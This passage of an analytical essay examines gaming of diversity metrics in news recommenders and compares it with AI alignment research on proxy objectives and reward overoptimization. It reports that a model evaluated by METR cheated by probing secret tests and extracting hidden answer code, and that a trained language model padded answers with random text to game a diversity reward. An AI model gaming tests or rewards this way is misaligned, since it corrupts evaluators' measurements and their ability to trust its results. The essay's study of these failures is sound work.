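After launch, the publisher needs to check whether the labels still mean the same thing. Each month, coders can label a random sample of articles from the pool and compare their labels with the official ones. If the share of articles officially labeled "opposed" rises from 10% to 20% while coders still find 10%, someone is probably retagging articles or the classifier has started to fail. To estimate a share of about 10% to within 3 percentage points, coders need to read about 385 articles, which takes about 19 hours at three minutes each.

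A second sample should come from the articles the reranker promotes, where false labels do the most damage. Publishers who know the audit dates could stop gaming the labels on just those days, so the sample should cover the whole month.

A single publisher can't tell from its own articles whether a viewpoint has disappeared from the news in general. *Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020) proposes that several news organizations share their articles from the same period, along with data on exactly how each article was presented to readers. Researchers could then estimate exposure to viewpoints across outlets and over time. Competitors may be reluctant to share such data, and an organization could leave out unflattering parts.

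### Secrecy, disclosure and the Digital Services Act

These checks work better if the people they cover can't prepare for them, and publishing a metric can make it easier to game. But hiding the metric leaves outsiders with a seriously incomplete picture of the system, and they can't judge it if its goals are secret. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes this conflict for AI in general.

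David Manheim, who helped write the earlier classification of Goodhart effects, treats secrecy as one of several strategies in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018), along with randomizing metrics, using a range of them, and choosing the exact metric after the fact. Randomization can remove the profit from a false tag even when everyone knows the rules. In the earlier example, an extra place earned a publisher 5 and changing a label cost 1. If the reranker picks one of five features at random to reward each day, faking one of them earns 5 × 1/5 − 1 = 0 on average. Faking all five earns 5 and costs 5, so the publisher still gains nothing. However, readers would get a recommender whose goal changes from day to day.

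Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and why they matter. They must also describe any options users have to change those parameters. They don't have to publish the formula or its exact weights. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

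The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and distributes it to the public at its users' request. Social networks fit this definition, but a newspaper's recommender for its own articles generally doesn't. An aggregator's status may depend on whether publishers upload their articles or the aggregator selects them itself. Article 27 also exempts most small companies. Many publishers would therefore disclose their diversity metrics only by choice.

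A sensible compromise is to publish the purpose, target, type of labels and audit results, but keep the withheld labels and the next audit sample private. Readers and critics could then challenge the goal without learning which articles the auditors will check.

### Ethics-washing

Disclosure can become ethics-washing, the box-ticking that Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn about. In her dissertation, Vrijenhoek connects this with the researcher Luke Munn's criticism that AI ethics principles are vague enough for companies to interpret in their own favor. She accepts that the criticism also applies to her metrics, because an organization can choose the feature and target that make it look good.

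She defends metrics on the grounds that choosing one forces an organization to state what it cares about and how it measures it. Outsiders can scrutinize that description even without access to the code. This argument is persuasive only if the organization publishes the description and a bad score has consequences. At the last Ekstra Bladet workshop, a participant asked what they could do if the numbers showed a recommender underperforming. A publisher could answer in advance by naming the score that triggers a review, the person responsible and the changes that person can make, including turning the reranker off.

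### Evaluation only, or supervised optimization

Some of these problems would shrink if publishers used diversity metrics only to evaluate recommenders. No algorithm would then be searching the available articles for lists that exploit the formula, and editors could still treat a low score as a reason to look more closely. The RADio metrics are currently used this way.

But evaluation also creates some optimization pressure. A team that compares 20 recommenders and deploys the one with the highest diversity score has weakly optimized the metric. This applies far less pressure than a reranker choosing from quadrillions of possible lists, but the pressure grows if the team repeats the comparison every month.

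If a publisher uses diversity metrics only for evaluation, its recommender can still optimize for clicks, which are also a flawed proxy. Vrijenhoek describes a study of Ekstra Bladet during the 2022 Danish election in which readers with personalized recommendations consumed more soft news than those shown the editors' front page. The effect was small, and the researchers had trouble attributing it to the recommender. Still, measuring such a shift is of little use to a publisher that doesn't act on it.

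The case for optimizing a diversity metric is strongest when its label closely matches the goal, as with a quota of domestic and world news or equal mentions for two parties. Audits then mainly have to catch wrong tags. Viewpoint scores match their goal less closely, so a publisher should use them only for evaluation until blind coders find more positions in the reranked lists. The publisher can then optimize the scores, but should raise λ only as far as the coders' results support.

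## What the case shows about specifying values for AI

A publisher that can't easily measure viewpoint exposure may optimize party mentions instead. AI researchers have studied the general form of this problem, since developers usually train an AI system to maximize a score that rarely covers everything they want. Theory and experiments on language models help explain some of the failures in news recommendation, but several results depend on conditions that a list of ten articles doesn't meet.

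### Attributes missing from the score

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. In one example, the designers of a content recommender care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100.

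Suppose the designers tell the recommender to maximize only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values and a minimum of 0 for each attribute, the result could be:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises throughout, but total value peaks midway and ends below where it started. An early gain in revenue, from 1 to 2, uses only 3 units of the budget of 100. A later gain, from 6 to 7, uses 13, which have to come from diversity or well-being.

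Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts toward its score. They also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large, whichever attributes the designer leaves out, if the trade-offs eventually become harmful and an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

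### Ten places on a page

A recommendation list is similarly limited, to ten places. Suppose a publisher values topic variety, viewpoint exposure, relevance and reliability, but its reranker maximizes only the number of topics. Each article has one topic and takes at most one position on fuel duty. The reader is interested in three topics, including fuel duty. The table shows the best possible results for the other attributes if the pool has suitable articles of every kind.

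| Topics in the list | Positions on fuel duty | Relevant articles | Reliable articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Viewpoint exposure and relevance compete with topic variety for places in the list, so they have to fall as variety increases. Reliability doesn't compete with variety, because every topic has a reliable article, so the proof that omitted attributes end up at their minimum doesn't apply to it. But the reranker still selects articles without regard to reliability. If 10% of the articles on each topic are unreliable, a list of ten will contain one unreliable article on average. Reliability starts to compete with variety when the rarest topics are covered mainly by weak sources.

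The loss is also limited, because a list can't have fewer than zero reliable articles. It could still be serious if all ten places went to false medical claims.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two remedies. The first holds the omitted attributes constant while the machine improves the others. In news, a reranker could swap articles only if the numbers of positions and reliable articles stayed the same. But someone has to measure those attributes, and the researchers acknowledge that a large set of unlisted attributes is hard to protect.

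The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. At each stage, the designer includes the attributes that add the most value for the resources they use. At the start of the first example, a small amount of attention adds seven times as much value when allocated to revenue as to diversity. When all four attributes reach 5, attention adds the same value to each, and the designer should stop. The guarantee holds only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. For a publisher, this supports raising λ in small steps and having coders check the lists each time.

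### Reward models and the falling curve

Many developers of language models train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens as this optimization gets stronger.

Asking people to rate enough answers would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimized answers for a proxy's score and checked them with the gold model.

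In one method, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This is a simple kind of reranking. The gold score rose and then fell, following the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original model's answers and the selected ones. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the gain disappears. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It returns to its starting value at $d = 4$, equivalent to choosing the best of about 24 million.

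Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. They found a similar curve for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward. Larger reward models and more training comparisons led to better gold scores. They attribute the fall in gold scores mainly to extremal Goodhart, since simple random errors would only have slowed the rise.

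A publisher can't use the formula to predict where a news reranker would peak. Its measure of optimization also works poorly for news rerankers. A reranker that always picks the same ten of 155 candidates has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 35 from random selection (using natural logarithms), whether the list is good or bad. Gao and colleagues themselves advise against using this divergence to compare different methods of optimization.

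Later work found the same problem in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length, which models often exploit, did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier research often takes the proxy as given, without accounting for how much preference data went into it. The paper models the amount of data and the strength of optimization as separate budgets. A publisher also has two budgets, the number of articles people label and the value of λ.

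Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new labels and retraining the reward model during optimization would raise the final gold score, but it wouldn't remove the losses from ordinary random error. The news equivalent would be to retrain a stance classifier on articles the reranker recently selected.

### Why the largest errors matter

How much a proxy misleads an optimizer depends partly on how often the proxy's errors are enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and examines what happens to the true value when an optimizer accepts only outcomes with very high proxy scores.

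If the error has a light tail, as in a normal distribution, very large errors are extremely rare. Raising the threshold then keeps raising the average true value, provided the error is independent of the true value and the true value has no upper limit. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, and the average true value ends up no higher than without optimization.

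The table compares the two cases when the true value is normally distributed with a variance of 1. Both errors have a variance of 3, and the heavy-tailed error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Average true value at a proxy score of 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average true value at a proxy score of 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Error that 1 article in 200 exceeds | 4.5 | 5.8 |
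| Error that 1 article in 2,000 exceeds | 5.7 | 12.9 |

The two proxies look equally good at a score of 4, so a test at mild settings wouldn't distinguish them. Enlarging the pool from 200 articles to 2,000 adds little to the largest error a publisher should expect when errors are normally distributed, but more than doubles it when they are heavy-tailed.

Strictly speaking, a finite pool can't have heavy-tailed errors, because one of its errors must be the largest. Kwa and colleagues make this point about language models, but still count errors as effectively heavy-tailed if they get large enough. In the earlier example of articles on a line, a single garbled page dominated the distance scores. If the pool is small, editors can read it and remove that page before the reranker runs.

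According to Kwa and colleagues, a score with an upper limit also prevents the catastrophic case. However, the limit only restricts how large an error can be. Jensen-Shannon divergence has such a limit, and maximizing it still favored ten recipes over a balanced debate.

Light tails aren't enough if the errors depend on the true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the proxy is right on average at every true value, but only middling outcomes have errors, so the highest scores go to overrated middling outcomes. A stance classifier could behave this way if it classified opinion columns correctly but misclassified ordinary reports, because some of those reports might get the highest "opposed" scores.

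Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They suspect that dependence between errors and true value explains the falling curve that Gao and colleagues found. None of the news experiments described earlier measured the tail of a viewpoint classifier's errors.

### Diversity rewards for language models

The closest technical parallel to news reranking is training that rewards a language model for giving varied answers. Post-training, the stage that makes models more useful, often makes their answers more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that how much diversity is lost depends on the reward. Models trained only with rewards for following instructions kept 99% of their original diversity on average, while those trained with rewards based on computer code kept 88%.

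Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, tried adding diversity to the reward. They asked models to recommend a city to visit and collected 100 answers from each. A model trained only for quality tended to repeat the same city. When the reward included the average distance between answers, the same calculation as ILD, two cities dominated. This is the attraction to extremes described earlier, but in a trained system.

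Their alternative treats each answer's embedding as an arrow and measures the volume the arrows span. For two arrows of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, the squared volume is $1-c^2$, so identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones score 1. With more answers, near-copies bring the volume close to 0, even when the answers form clusters that are far apart. This method produced the most varied set of cities.

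The better formula did not prevent a different exploit. When the quality reward depended only on a correct final answer, the model learned to answer the question first and then add random or irrelevant text, which made its responses look diverse. Chen and colleagues switched to a reward model to judge quality. They also acknowledge that the quality of the embeddings limits their method.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards for diverse wording with rewards for diverse meaning. The wording reward counted four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer to the same prompt. The meaning reward used a classifier to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

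| Training reward | Distinct four-word sequences | Answers with distinct meanings |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 92.8% | 2.08 |
| Quality and wording | 95.6% | 3.59 |
| Quality and meaning | 96.0% | 5.49 |

The wording scores hardly differ, but the number of meanings more than doubles between the lowest and highest rows. Word-based ILD on MIND had a similar weakness, with scores so close to the maximum that they barely distinguished the recommenders.

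The column for meanings isn't fully independent evidence, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human-labeled data as the benchmark's classifier. Their tests on competition mathematics are more convincing because a program checked the answers. The wording reward often led a model to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was. The model's first-attempt accuracy with this reward was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for training on quality alone. With the meaning reward, accuracy rose to 26.9%, and the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts rose from 53% to 61%.

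So optimizing for diversity can improve the real goal if the proxy is good enough. Li and colleagues also multiply quality by diversity, so a worthless answer gets no reward, however unusual it is. Most news rerankers instead add a diversity bonus to the relevance score, so a large bonus can make up for poor relevance. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) similarly calculates diversity only among outputs that still do the required task. A publisher would do much the same by removing irrelevant and unreliable articles before measuring diversity.

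### A test score that depends on cheating

More capable systems can exploit the test itself. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it counts such cases:

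- If cheating counts as failure, the time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also says that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

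Editors who audit diversity face the same choice about what to count. Suppose five articles in a list of ten are labeled "opposed" to a policy, but editors find that three of them support it. The opposing share is 50% according to the labels, 29% if the editors discard those three articles, and 20% if they correct the labels.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A reranker has no plan and can't look for the auditors' withheld labels, so it doesn't cheat in the way GPT-5.6 Sol did. METR worries that future models that misbehave less often in tests may have learned to avoid detection. A publisher doesn't have this reason to distrust a reranker that passes an audit, although outside publishers may be hiding false tags.

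Some theories of AI misalignment require a system that plans ahead. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system can earn a large reward for reaching its real goal, but must then wait a long time before it can earn another. If the proxy also gives a small reward for an intermediate step, the system earns more by staying at that step forever. To use invented numbers, 100 points every 1,000 steps averages 0.1 points per step, which is less than 1 point at every step. An ordinary reranker scores each list separately, so this problem does not arise. Managers could behave like the system in the example if they kept collecting good diversity scores and never checked whether readers were better informed.

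People can also read a reranker's formula, calculate which value of λ brings a given article into the list, and turn the reranker off. A reward model with billions of parameters is harder to inspect. The difference is smaller when the reranker relies on a neural stance classifier, because the classifier's labels are much harder to explain than the formula that uses them.

The most important difference is that editors have no agreed goal, whereas Gao and colleagues have a gold model, Kwa and colleagues assume a true value, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume one person with one set of preferences. In the earlier example of a pool in which 90% of the articles support a policy, an evenly split list is ideal for an editor who wants equal shares, but not for one who wants the list to match the proportions in the pool. Perfect viewpoint labels wouldn't settle that disagreement. A better proxy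 can measure how well a list serves a particular model of democracy, but it can't determine which model the publisher should choose.

One can reasonably argue that the comparison with AI is misleading. People gamed hospital targets long before they trained reward models, and a publisher can understand its problem without any theory of AI. Describing an editorial dispute as a technical failure may also encourage managers to leave it to engineers. And no news experiment has measured how viewpoint exposure changes across the full range of optimization, so results from language models could make the failure seem better established in news than it is.

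These objections are strong where the comparison attributes plans to a reranker or assumes that everyone agrees on the goal. They are weaker where it concerns selection, because best-of-n and news reranking both choose the highest-scoring options from a pool. Errors in the score can therefore affect both, even though neither plans ahead.

The contrast over values also comes partly from how researchers set up their studies. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Developers of a language model that serves people with different politics also have to decide how to combine those people's preferences, and a single reward score can hide that decision.
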